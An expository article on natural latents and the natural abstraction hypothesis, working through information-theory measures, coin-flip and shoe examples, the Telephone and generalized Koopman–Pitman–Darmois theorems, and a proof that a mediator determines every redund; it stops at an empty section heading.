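# What natural latent theorems prove and what the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

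## Latent variables and the measures of information used here

The theory of natural latents concerns whether two agents that predict the same things must also share concepts. An agent here is anything that holds a probability model of its surroundings, such as a person or a trained neural network. The things it predicts are called observables. To explain why observables are correlated, an agent usually adds variables that nobody observes, which statisticians call latents. For example, a psychologist who notices that pupils with good marks in one subject tend to have good marks in others may explain the marks, which are observables, by a general ability, which is a latent.

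In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's latents must be recoverable from another's. Their examples include a human and an AI system, people from different cultures, and an old scientific theory and its replacement. Philosophers knew before neural networks existed that two agents making the same predictions does not guarantee that their latents are recoverable from each other.

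### Same predictions, different insides

The best-known form of this difficulty comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) that "there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* quotes this line alongside Quine's other versions of the thesis. Some such alternatives are easy to construct. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one but predicts exactly the same observations. Quine agreed with the common-sense view that only the labels have changed. He asked whether our whole system of the world has rivals that no redefinition of terms, "however devious", could reconcile with it, and he left that question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine’s Underdetermination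 Thesis*, has since proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list.

The same thing happens in probability models small enough to check by hand. A long spreadsheet records two coin flips in each row. Out of every sixteen rows, about five are heads-heads, five tails-tails, three heads-tails and three tails-heads. Alice and Bob (names taken from Wentworth and Lorell) both predict these frequencies, and each has an explanation for them.

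Alice imagines a box holding equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads with probability 3/4, the other with probability 1/4. For each row, somebody draws a coin from the box and flips it twice. Her latent is the kind of coin drawn. Bob imagines a hidden switch that is up or down with equal probability. When the switch is up, the first flip is heads and the second is heads with probability 5/8. When it is down, the first flip is tails and the second is heads with probability 3/8. His latent is the position of the switch.

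| Row | Alice's calculation | Bob's calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | ½·¾·¾ + ½·¼·¼ | ½·⅝ | 5/16 |
| heads, tails | ½·¾·¼ + ½·¼·¾ | ½·⅜ | 3/16 |
| tails, heads | ½·¼·¾ + ½·¾·¼ | ½·⅜ | 3/16 |
| tails, tails | ½·¼·¼ + ½·¾·¾ | ½·⅝ | 5/16 |

More rows will never distinguish the two models, and this time they differ in more than their labels. Bob's switch is the first flip under another name. Someone who knows its position can guess Alice's coin correctly three times in four, and guessing the switch from the coin is no more reliable.

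Bob uses part of the data as an explanation, which may look like a cheat. The blog post *minimal motivation of natural latents* relies on the same move. In a spreadsheet with any number of columns, all the columns but one, taken together, always qualify as a latent. Another post, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, gives a less contrived example, in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die and Bob models the same numbers with a large, messy neural network.

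The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reviews a reply to Quine by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. They pointed out that theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because new instruments change what counts as observable. Adding a third coin flip to each row likewise makes Alice's and Bob's predictions differ. After two heads, Alice gives a third head a probability of 0.70, while Bob gives it 0.625 if his switch governs the third flip as it does the second. Wentworth and Lorell's set-up allows this, because their agents need to agree only about a chosen set of observables.

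Statisticians ran into the problem in the 1920s. Charles Spearman had explained correlated test scores by a single factor of general intelligence, *g*. Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, noted that more than one constructed variable could serve as *g*. He reasoned that if *m* common factors drive *p* test scores, and each score also has its own disturbance, then the *p* observed scores would have to determine *m* + *p* hidden values. So even a statistician who knew every parameter of the model exactly could not recover the factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, follows the dispute from the 1920s to modern generative networks and shows that the factors become determinate as the number of tests that fit the model grows without limit. Indeterminacy is therefore a matter of degree, and a unit for measuring it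 is useful.

### Entropy, information and divergence

Five quantities, all measured in bits, are enough for the theorems. Alice and Bob's spreadsheet can illustrate each one, with X1 as the first flip and X2 as the second.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.81 bits if the coin lands heads three times in four, and 0 bits if the coin has two heads.

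Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ P(x) H(Y|X=x)

In the spreadsheet, the second flip matches the first with probability 5/8, so the first flip is a weak clue to the second, and H(X2|X1) is 0.954 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

I(X1;X2) = H(X2) − H(X2|X1)

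Here it is 1 − 0.954, or about 0.046 bits. The quantity is symmetric: the second flip is exactly as informative about the first.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|X1,Λ)

If Λ is Alice's coin, both terms are 0.81 bits and the difference is zero. Extra knowledge can also raise the information two variables share. If Λ is instead the answer to "do the two flips match?", someone who knows Λ can determine the second flip from the first, and the shared information rises from 0.046 bits to 1 bit.

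The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is the average number of extra bits per row needed to compress data from P with a code designed for Q. Suppose Q treats the spreadsheet as two independent fair flips, with a probability of 1/4 for every outcome. The divergence is then 0.046 bits. This equals the mutual information because I(X1;X2) is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one in which X1 and X2 keep their separate frequencies but are independent.

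### Independence given a latent

Repeated flips of a coin are not independent for a person who does not know its bias. Suppose Alice has one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one that lands heads with probability 1/4. Before the first flip, she gives heads on the second a probability of 1/2. If the first lands heads, she suspects that she has the heads-prone coin, and her probability of heads on the second rises to 5/8. But if she reads the coin's label and learns that it is the heads-prone one, her probability is 3/4 whatever the result of the first flip, because that result could only have helped her predict the second by indicating which coin she had.

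This is conditional independence:

P(x1,x2|λ) = P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ)

This condition is equivalent to I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell call it mediation, and they call a latent that meets it a mediator. They require both agents' latents to meet it, reasoning that someone modeling how data arise normally wants the latents to explain all the interaction between the observables. When the condition holds only approximately, I(X1;X2|Λ) is the approximation error in bits.

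Bob's switch also satisfies mediation. Once its position is known, the first flip has no uncertainty left to share with the second. Mediation is therefore a fairly weak condition, because both a sensible hypothesis about coins and a mere copy of the data satisfy it.

An observable can be larger than a single flip. In the example of the die and the neural network, X1 is the first hundred numbers and X2 is the next hundred. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this separation.

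### When one variable is a function of another

Y is a function of X when every value X can take goes with exactly one value of Y. In the spreadsheet, the number of heads in a row is a function of the row, but the row is not a function of the number of heads, because "one head" fits both heads-tails and tails-heads.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero exactly when Y is a function of X. It is the average, over the possible values of X, of the uncertainty left in Y, and none of the terms in it can be negative. If the average is zero, every term must be zero, so each possible x leaves a single y with probability 1, and f(x) is that y. Conversely, if Y = f(X), knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|X) = 0. For the number of heads N, H(N|X1,X2) is 0, while H(X1,X2|N) is 0.375 bits, because one bit of uncertainty remains in the six rows out of sixteen that contain one head.

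The formula also covers approximate cases. One flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which of her two coins Alice holds. A batch of ten flips leaves about 0.16 bits, so the coin is nearly a function of the batch.

The opening question can now be stated precisely. Write ΛA for Alice's latent and ΛB for Bob's. Her latent is translatable into his if H(ΛA|ΛB) is zero or close to it. For the coin and the switch, H(ΛA|ΛB) and H(ΛB|ΛA) both happen to be 0.81 bits, so neither latent is translatable into the other. Wentworth and Lorell look for a property of ΛA that Alice can check in her own model and that guarantees ΛA is translatable into any mediator Bob might use.

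### Reading a diagram as an equation

The original papers mostly state such conditions as pictures. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and it stands for a product in which each variable has a probability given the variables that point to it. The diagram for mediation has arrows from the latent to both observables, X1 ← Λ → X2, and it stands for the equation

P(λ,x1,x2) = P(λ) P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ)

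Textbooks tend to use diagrams of this sort to define a distribution. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a post that laid the groundwork for the theorems, starts with a distribution and uses a diagram to describe a property of it. Unlike the arrows in a causal diagram, these arrows do not represent causes. In the post's example, a widget picks up errors as it moves down an assembly line, and the arrows can instead run outward from the third step, including backward in time, without changing what the diagram implies about the probabilities. An arrow also doesn't imply that two variables depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell note that variables that are all independent satisfy every possible diagram over them.

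When a distribution satisfies a diagram only roughly, the error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product on the right-hand side. For the mediation diagram this error is the conditional mutual information from above, and a few lines of algebra show it:

D( P(λ,x1,x2) ‖ P(λ) P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ) )

= Σ P(λ,x1,x2) log₂ [ P(λ) P(x1,x2|λ) / ( P(λ) P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ) ) ]

= Σ P(λ) Σ P(x1,x2|λ) log₂ [ P(x1,x2|λ) / ( P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ) ) ]

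= I(X1;X2|Λ)

The second line factors the true probability into P(λ) times P(x1,x2|λ), and P(λ) then cancels inside the logarithm. In the third line, the inner sum is the mutual information between X1 and X2 at a fixed value of the latent, and the outer sum averages it over all values. On the spreadsheet, the diagram's error is 0 bits when the latent is Alice's coin, 0.046 bits when it is constant, and 1 bit when it is whether the flips match.

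Wentworth and Lorell also write Y ← X → Y to mean that Y is a function of X. Read as a mediation diagram, it puts X between Y and a second copy of Y, and the two copies can be independent given X only if X determines Y. The same formula gives the error as I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|Y,X), which equals H(Y|X) because the last term is zero. The diagrams are useful in practice because, when a proof combines several of them, the error in its conclusion is at most the sum of their errors. An exact argument can therefore be turned into an approximate one with little extra work.

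Wentworth and Lorell use these tools to prove that if Alice's latent is a natural latent, meaning it satisfies mediation and a further condition called redundancy, then it can be computed from any mediator Bob uses for the same observables. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much broader claim that humans, trained networks and a wide range of other minds in fact learn and use the same concepts.

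## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in April 2021, more than four years before he and Lorell published *Natural Latents*. The wording of the hypothesis has changed since 2021. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. An engineer who wants to predict what a computer will do can ignore its electrons and track the voltages at various points on the chip. Usually the engineer can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logic circuit. An abstraction is natural if many different minds would arrive at it.

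### The version of 2021

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away", in space or in time, fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, when perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, until an observer knows nothing about where each ball is. The energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, so they are the only information that helps predict the state of the box much later.

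Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth called the first two claims empirical and the third more mathematical. He hoped to prove theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, but expected to need experiments to work out what those theorems should be. He planned experiments for each claim. To test abstractability, he would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, he would check whether people recognize the resulting summaries. To test convergence, he would train a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known and look for those abstractions inside the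 predictor. His eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard form.

Convergence concerns what a system uses internally, so matching predictions such as Alice's and Bob's do not establish it.

The 2021 post contains two versions of human-compatibility. Its opening lines equate the low-dimensional summaries with the concepts humans typically use. Its closing summary claims only that most high-level human concepts are natural, and an undated set of Wentworth's slides also uses the phrase "most human concepts". An excellent summary of some system that no human had ever thought of would contradict the first version but be consistent with the second.

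In a comment on the post, John Maxwell also distinguished a "unique abstraction hypothesis" from a "useful abstraction hypothesis". Under the first, each phenomenon has a single natural description, which both humans and an AI system would use. Under the second, there are several workable descriptions, but few enough that an AI system searching widely would find the human ones among them. Maxwell believed only the second, because competing schools of scientists seem to describe the same phenomenon in different ways.

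### The subclaims of 2023

In March 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person, Chan, Lang and Jenner divided the hypothesis differently in *Natural Abstractions*. They separated two hypotheses that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information. Either could be true without the other. Minds might share concepts that this mathematics doesn't describe, or the mathematics might define a neat set of summaries that most minds don't use.

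They list eight subclaims under these two headings. Before these comes a background claim, numbered 0, that our universe allows good abstractions at all. The computer chip is an example of claim 0, and they regard some version of this claim as uncontroversial. The universality hypothesis has four parts.

Claim 1a is that *most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions*. One system might track a rotating gear's angle and speed, another its mass, and a third its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. It is unsettled which systems "most" includes. Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

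Claim 1b is that *the abstractions that most systems use form a roughly discrete set*. A mind could track only a mixture aω + bT of the gear's speed ω and its temperature T. Varying the numbers a and b gives infinitely many such quantities, each of which keeps slightly different information. According to 1b, real minds use ω and T rather than these mixtures. The claim allows a concept to vary somewhat between minds, since its best version may depend on a mind's values and surroundings, but not so much that neighboring concepts merge.

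1c. *Most general-purpose systems can learn the same abstractions.* Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept from very few examples after moving somewhere cold. If this ability is general, the concepts of a future AI system should not be fundamentally alien to people, though a larger system may track more detail than a human brain can hold.

Claim 1d is that *humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions.* Chan and colleagues mention image generators that form a concept of trees, and the chess program AlphaZero, which learned concepts that human players use. The hypothesis does not include the converse claim that humans use every natural abstraction, so humans may lack many of them. This resolves the ambiguity in the 2021 wording in favor of the weaker version.

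If a word could refer to any of a million discrete concepts, a listener could identify the right one with about twenty yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. No finite number of such answers would single out one point in a continuum. People learn words from a handful of examples, so something must narrow the candidates. It could be the structure of the world, as 1b requires, or the similarity between the speaker's and listener's brains.

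The redundant information hypothesis also has four parts.

Claim 2a is that *natural abstractions are functions of redundantly encoded information*. Averaging the velocities of the atoms in any small patch of the gear, and adjusting for the patch's distance from the axis, gives an estimate of the gear's speed, but not of a single atom's velocity in a distant patch. The converse of 2a fails here too. Speed and temperature are both redundantly encoded, so every mixture aω + bT is as well, but 2a does not imply that these mixtures are natural. The claim that natural abstractions are discrete therefore needs other support.

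We can make redundancy precise using resampling or minimal latents. Resampling starts with a set of variables, such as the states of ten patches of the gear. We pick a patch at random, discard its state, and draw a new one consistent with the other nine, then repeat this many times. The jitter of individual atoms soon becomes unrelated to its starting value. If every patch fixes the gear's speed exactly, the speed never changes, because the other nine patches still fix it each time we redraw one. If the patches fix it only roughly, small errors accumulate and the speed slowly drifts. The redundant information is the information about the original states that remains in the final ones.

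The other definition uses mediation. Given a minimal latent, all the variables are independent of one another, and any other variable that makes them independent already contains whatever the minimal latent reveals about them. Chan and colleagues connect the two definitions with an argument they describe as informal. Any nine of the ten patches together form a mediator, because once they are known only one patch is left to vary. The minimal latent therefore contains no information about the gear that is missing from those nine, so redrawing the tenth patch leaves the minimal latent unchanged. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other subclaims.

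Claim 2c is that *most information in our universe is not redundant*. Without this, almost anything would qualify under 2a, so 2a would rule out very little. In the gear, nearly all the information is in the motions of the separate atoms, and very little of it can be inferred from elsewhere.

2d: *Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for 2c.* A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because noise wipes out any influence from a hair as it passes through the many layers of air between them, while the effects of the cat's position and direction persist.

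### A discrete set that is cheap to use

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argued that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar. Wentworth's reply in the comments mainly emphasized discreteness. He wrote that any given environment has a specific, discrete set of abstractions that are natural for agents interacting with it. A fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may pick some up only when it needs them. A narrower or weaker agent uses a subset, and agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

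Under this version, two strong agents in the same environment should share almost all of their abstractions. Two weak agents might share few, and the hypothesis predicts only that each draws its abstractions from the discrete set rather than from a continuum of mixtures.

Harwood asked whether modeling the world without natural abstractions was supposed to be impossible. Wentworth answered that it is possible but far less efficient. An agent can reason correctly at a lower level, but this may take exponentially more computation or data. It can also use a summary that does not match the world, but its predictions will be wrong. Wentworth's claim is that reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. In an earlier example of his, which Chan and colleagues quote, a chair has 300 patches of wood with two possible states each, so a full table of their joint probabilities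 has about 10⁹⁰ entries. The example shows that brute force is infeasible, but it leaves open whether there is only one efficient alternative. Two quite different summaries could both be efficient and accurate, as Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis allows.

Wentworth also told Harwood that one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals, constraints or selection pressures don't converge on the same concepts. He said this test applies only if the systems share mostly the same environment, their circumstances reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and they have actually acquired those capabilities. For example, an islander who has no concept of a laptop because there are none on the island is not a counterexample. The third condition is the hardest to apply, because a defender can always explain a mismatch by saying that one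 of the systems isn't capable enough. A fair test would need a measure of general capability that doesn't depend on which concepts a system uses.

Another commenter on Harwood's post gave a more specific test. If researchers looked for natural latents in different AI systems and found no convergence in how those systems represent reality, he would count that as evidence against the hypothesis, or even as disproof. But he held that the hypothesis applies only to systems that satisfy certain mathematical assumptions, and he thought the open question was how restrictive those assumptions are.

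### The Telephone theorem

Before the theory of natural latents, Wentworth offered two mathematical results in support of the hypothesis. The first, from August 2021, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* treats the physical world as a long game of this kind. We rely on many layers of air to measure a toaster's temperature from across a room, and each layer is affected only by the layers next to it.

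Call the original message M0 and the later ones M1, M2 and so on. Each message depends only on the one before it, so information about the original can only decline:

I(M0;M1) ≥ I(M0;M2) ≥ I(M0;M3) ≥ … ≥ 0

A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing. The later steps therefore pass on almost perfectly whatever information survives in the long run.

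Suppose the message carries a fair yes-or-no answer, which each player reverses with probability 1/10. After one step, the message holds 0.53 bits of information about the original answer. It holds 0.08 bits after five steps and 0.008 bits after ten, and the amount approaches zero as the number of steps grows. If every player also preserves the length of the message, the last player receives a message of the original length, however many players there are.

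The theorem identifies the form in which information survives. Suppose a step from Mn to Mn+1 loses nothing about M0. Then someone who hears Mn and someone who hears Mn+1 must have the same beliefs about M0. Let fn(Mn) stand for those beliefs, that is, for the probability distribution of M0 given Mn. With probability 1,

fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1)

Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint. The quantity fn(Mn) contains all the information about M0 that is in Mn. If the messages are snapshots of a box of gas at successive times, the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules satisfy such constraints.

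The constraint only has to be exact in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new string. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No string exactly matches the one it was cut from, but the average length at step n differs from the average at the previous step by an error with variance of only σ²/2ⁿ. These variances add up to σ² over infinitely many steps, so in the limit the average length still gives as much information about the first string's length as one measurement with error variance σ².

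Chan and colleagues turned the argument into a formal proof that covers convergence in the limit. In their version, too, the surviving quantity can be the distribution of M0 given Mn. A critical reader had already objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that this makes the theorem close to a tautology, because we can always predict M0 from our beliefs about M0, and those beliefs must eventually stop getting worse. Wentworth wanted the surviving quantities to be things like temperature and pressure, but the theorem gives no general method for finding such quantities.

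Even if there were such a method, the theorem would not imply that minds converge, because it doesn't model a learner. It describes what information is available at the end of a chain, and an agent there might use all, some or none of it. The surviving quantity also depends on which chain we choose. Two agents on different sides of the toaster receive their information through different layers of air, and the theorem doesn't compare what reaches them.

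### The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

The second result is about how data can be summarized. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity θ. To estimate the center and spread of a normal distribution, we need only the mean and variance of the measurements, whether there are a thousand or a million. For some other distributions, no summary of fixed size is sufficient. For example, estimating the center of a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, requires the whole list of measurements if we want to lose no information.

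The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem identifies the distributions that allow a fixed-size summary. For independent measurements from the same distribution, and under some regularity conditions, such a summary exists only if the probability has the form

P(x1,…,xn|θ) = h(x1)…h(xn) exp( f(θ) · [g(x1) + … + g(xn)] ) / Z(θ)

Distributions of this form make up the exponential families. The function g turns each measurement into a short list of numbers, and the sum of these lists is the summary. The function f does the same for θ, h weights each measurement without regard to θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Coin flips are the simplest case. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, a sequence of n flips with k heads has probability

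θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1−θ)ⁿ exp( k ln[θ/(1−θ)] )

so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic.

Real systems rarely consist of independent, identical parts. Wentworth's generalization drops both assumptions and requires only that each variable interact directly with few others. If a D-dimensional summary captures everything about θ, most of the variables must follow the exponential form. There are fewer than k²D exceptions, where k is the most variables that any one variable interacts with directly. With a million variables, k = 6 and a ten-dimensional summary, there are fewer than 360 exceptions.

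The statistician Persi Diaconis found the original theorem paradoxical. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, and under the theorem this seems possible only if nature follows special laws that nobody believes in. Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, reports two resolutions that Diaconis suggested. The summary can grow with the amount of data, or it can keep approximately all the information. Human concepts surely keep information only approximately, a case the original theorem does not cover.

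The generalized theorem is also conditional. It assumes that a small summary exists and derives the form of the distribution, so it cannot be evidence that small summaries are common. Wentworth hoped to apply it to redundant information, but he told Chan and colleagues that his proof was wrong and that the result was probably false. Like the Telephone theorem, it does not include a learner. Even if θ has a perfect small summary, a mind that does not care about θ has no reason to compute that summary.

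A proof of convergence would need what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result of the form "systems under this selection pressure develop that property". Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that no selection theorem implied any version of the universality hypothesis. In May of that year, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* proposed a better foundation than the Telephone theorem, his main one for about a year and a half. Wentworth and Lorell later included two agents in the mathematics, but took the agents' latents as given and left open how either agent came to have them.

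### The claims, numbered

The various wordings contain ten claims that need separate evidence:

1. Abstractability: for most systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
2. Mechanism: this happens mainly because interactions are local, and noise and chaos destroy most information on the way.
3. Redundancy: natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system each contain.
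4. Formalization: a precise definition, such as resampling, the minimal latent or the natural latent, captures that information.
5. Common stock: most cognitive systems draw their abstractions from the same limited set.
6. Discreteness: the members of that set are distinct and do not shade into one another.
7. Learnability: a general-purpose system can learn any member of the set when it needs to, within the limits of its size.
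8. Human use: most high-level human concepts belong to the set.
9. Machine use: the concepts of trained machine-learning models belong to the set.
10. Cheapness: a system that avoids the set must spend far more computation or data, or else make worse predictions.

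## What the translation theorems prove

Alice's coin and Bob's switch led to identical predictions, but neither was a function of the other. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing what his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The proof is a few lines long and has a separate error term for each assumption that can fail by a few bits.

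### The setting

Three assumptions connect Alice's model with Bob's. The first is that both assign the same joint probabilities P(x1,x2) to the observables. The agreement must be exact, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their error bounds don't cover small differences in these probabilities. The second is that Alice and Bob divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way. The third, mediation, is that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent ΛA in Alice's model and given the latent ΛB in Bob's. Each latent may consist of many variables.

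Suppose each row of a table describes a pair of shoes. X1 is the left shoe's size and whether it is scuffed, and X2 is the same information about the right shoe. There are four equally common sizes, 38 to 41. Both shoes in a pair have the same size, and each is scuffed with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The size is a mediator, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the right shoe by looking at the left one.

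The result depends on the agreed division. If Alice and Bob instead put both sizes into X1 and both scuff records into X2, the two observables are independent. Bob can then use a constant as his latent, and a shoe size can't be computed from a constant.

A latent Λ is a redund if each observable alone determines it, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a viewer can tell the color of a bicycle in a photograph from any small patch of the bicycle. The condition is equivalent to H(Λ|X1) = 0 and H(Λ|X2) = 0. When it holds only approximately, these two conditional entropies are the redundancy errors.

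A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Of four candidate latents for the shoes, only the size qualifies:

| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whether the size is above 39 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| everything about the left shoe | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| a constant | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

Knowing only whether the size is above 39 leaves unexplained one bit of the information the two shoes share. A full description of the left shoe explains all the information they share, but it also includes a scuff that the right shoe provides no information about.

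This is the deterministic natural latent. In a March 2025 draft of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell claimed only that Alice's latents could be "faithfully expressed in terms of" Bob's, and they used a weaker form of redundancy that allows a latent to contain independent noise. A machine-checked proof, announced in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, now connects the two definitions.

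### A mediator determines every redund

By Theorem 1, if a mediator Λ and a redund Λ' are latents over the same observables, then Λ' is a function of Λ.

The exact case can be proved without information theory. Given any value λ of the mediator Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both equal Λ', so they always equal each other. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. If f1(X1) could be either "red" or "blue", then f2(X2), being independent, would sometimes be "blue" when f1(X1) was "red". So each value of Λ determines exactly one value of Λ'.

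When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes an inequality:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

To prove it, start with the uncertainty about Λ' that remains for someone who knows Λ, and divide it into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would still be left:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ'|X1), because learning Λ as well cannot increase the average uncertainty.

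For the other term, add X2 to Λ'. The pair contains at least as much information about X1 as Λ' does by itself:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ)

The chain rule for mutual information counts what the pair reveals about X1 in two stages, first what X2 reveals and then what Λ' adds:

I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ)

The first of these is the mediation error. The second is information about Λ', so it cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ' that is there to remove:

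I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X2,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X2)

Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

If Λ is Bob's latent and Λ' is Alice's, the mediation error depends only on Bob's model, and the two redundancy errors depend only on Alice's. No term requires a joint probability for the two latents, which neither model supplies, so the bound holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models.

In the exact case, the proof also shows how to translate. Given a value of Bob's latent, one applies Alice's function f1 to any x1 that his model allows at that value. Every allowed x1 gives the same answer.

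Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. They start from the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 and attach one copy of Λ' to each observable:

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

By the Dangly Bit Lemma, attaching a copy of Λ' to X1 adds at most H(Λ'|X1) bits of error, and likewise for X2. Dropping the observables then leaves Λ' ← Λ → Λ', which means that Λ' is a function of Λ. The argument needs two observables, one for each copy of Λ'. With only one, there is nothing to make independent, so even a constant counts as a mediator.

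With more than two observables, it is enough to apply the argument to any two of them, or to any two groups that don't overlap.

### The median of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate Theorem 1 with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. The bias is the probability of heads, and before flipping she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, which gives X1, and then another 1,000 times, which gives X2. The mediator Λ is the bias, and its mediation error is exactly zero. The redund Λ' is the median of the first batch, which is just the side that came up more often. (Their script counts a tie as heads.)

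The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) = 0. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but the two can differ when the bias is close to 1/2. Their script sums over all 1,001² combinations of head counts and gives H(Λ'|X2) = 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of 1/2. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to one bit.

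The paper states the bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, using the larger of the two redundancy errors for both batches. This gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to improve on this by tracking the errors separately. The inequality above already does so:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits

The actual value is lower still. If the bias is θ and close to 1/2, the proportion of heads in 1,000 flips is approximately normal, with mean θ and standard deviation 0.5/√1000, or about 0.0158. The probability that heads wins is therefore about Φ(z), where z = (θ − 1/2)/0.0158 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Averaging over all values of θ gives

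H(Λ'|Λ) ≈ 0.0158 × ∫ h(Φ(z)) dz ≈ 0.0158 × 2.606 ≈ 0.041 bits

The same approximation explains the script's figure. Someone who has seen the second batch has to allow for chance in both batches, while someone who knows the bias has to allow for it only in the first. This widens the range of doubtful cases by a factor of √2 for the person who has seen the second batch, and 0.041 × √2 is 0.058.

These amounts are easier to judge as error rates. If H(Λ'|Λ) is ε bits, the best guess at Λ' from Λ is wrong at most ε/2 of the time. The paper's bound of 0.12 bits allows an error rate of up to about 6%, and the tighter bound allows up to 2.9%. The actual error rate for someone who guesses the median from Carol's bias is about 1.3%.

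The median is a redund but not a natural latent, because it leaves most of the information the batches share unexplained. If heads won the first batch by 950 to 50, Carol expects a very different second batch than if heads won by 510 to 490. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 bits remain after she learns the median. The theorem also works in only one direction here. The bias nearly determines the median, but Carol can infer little about the bias from the median beyond which side of 1/2 it is probably on.

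### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

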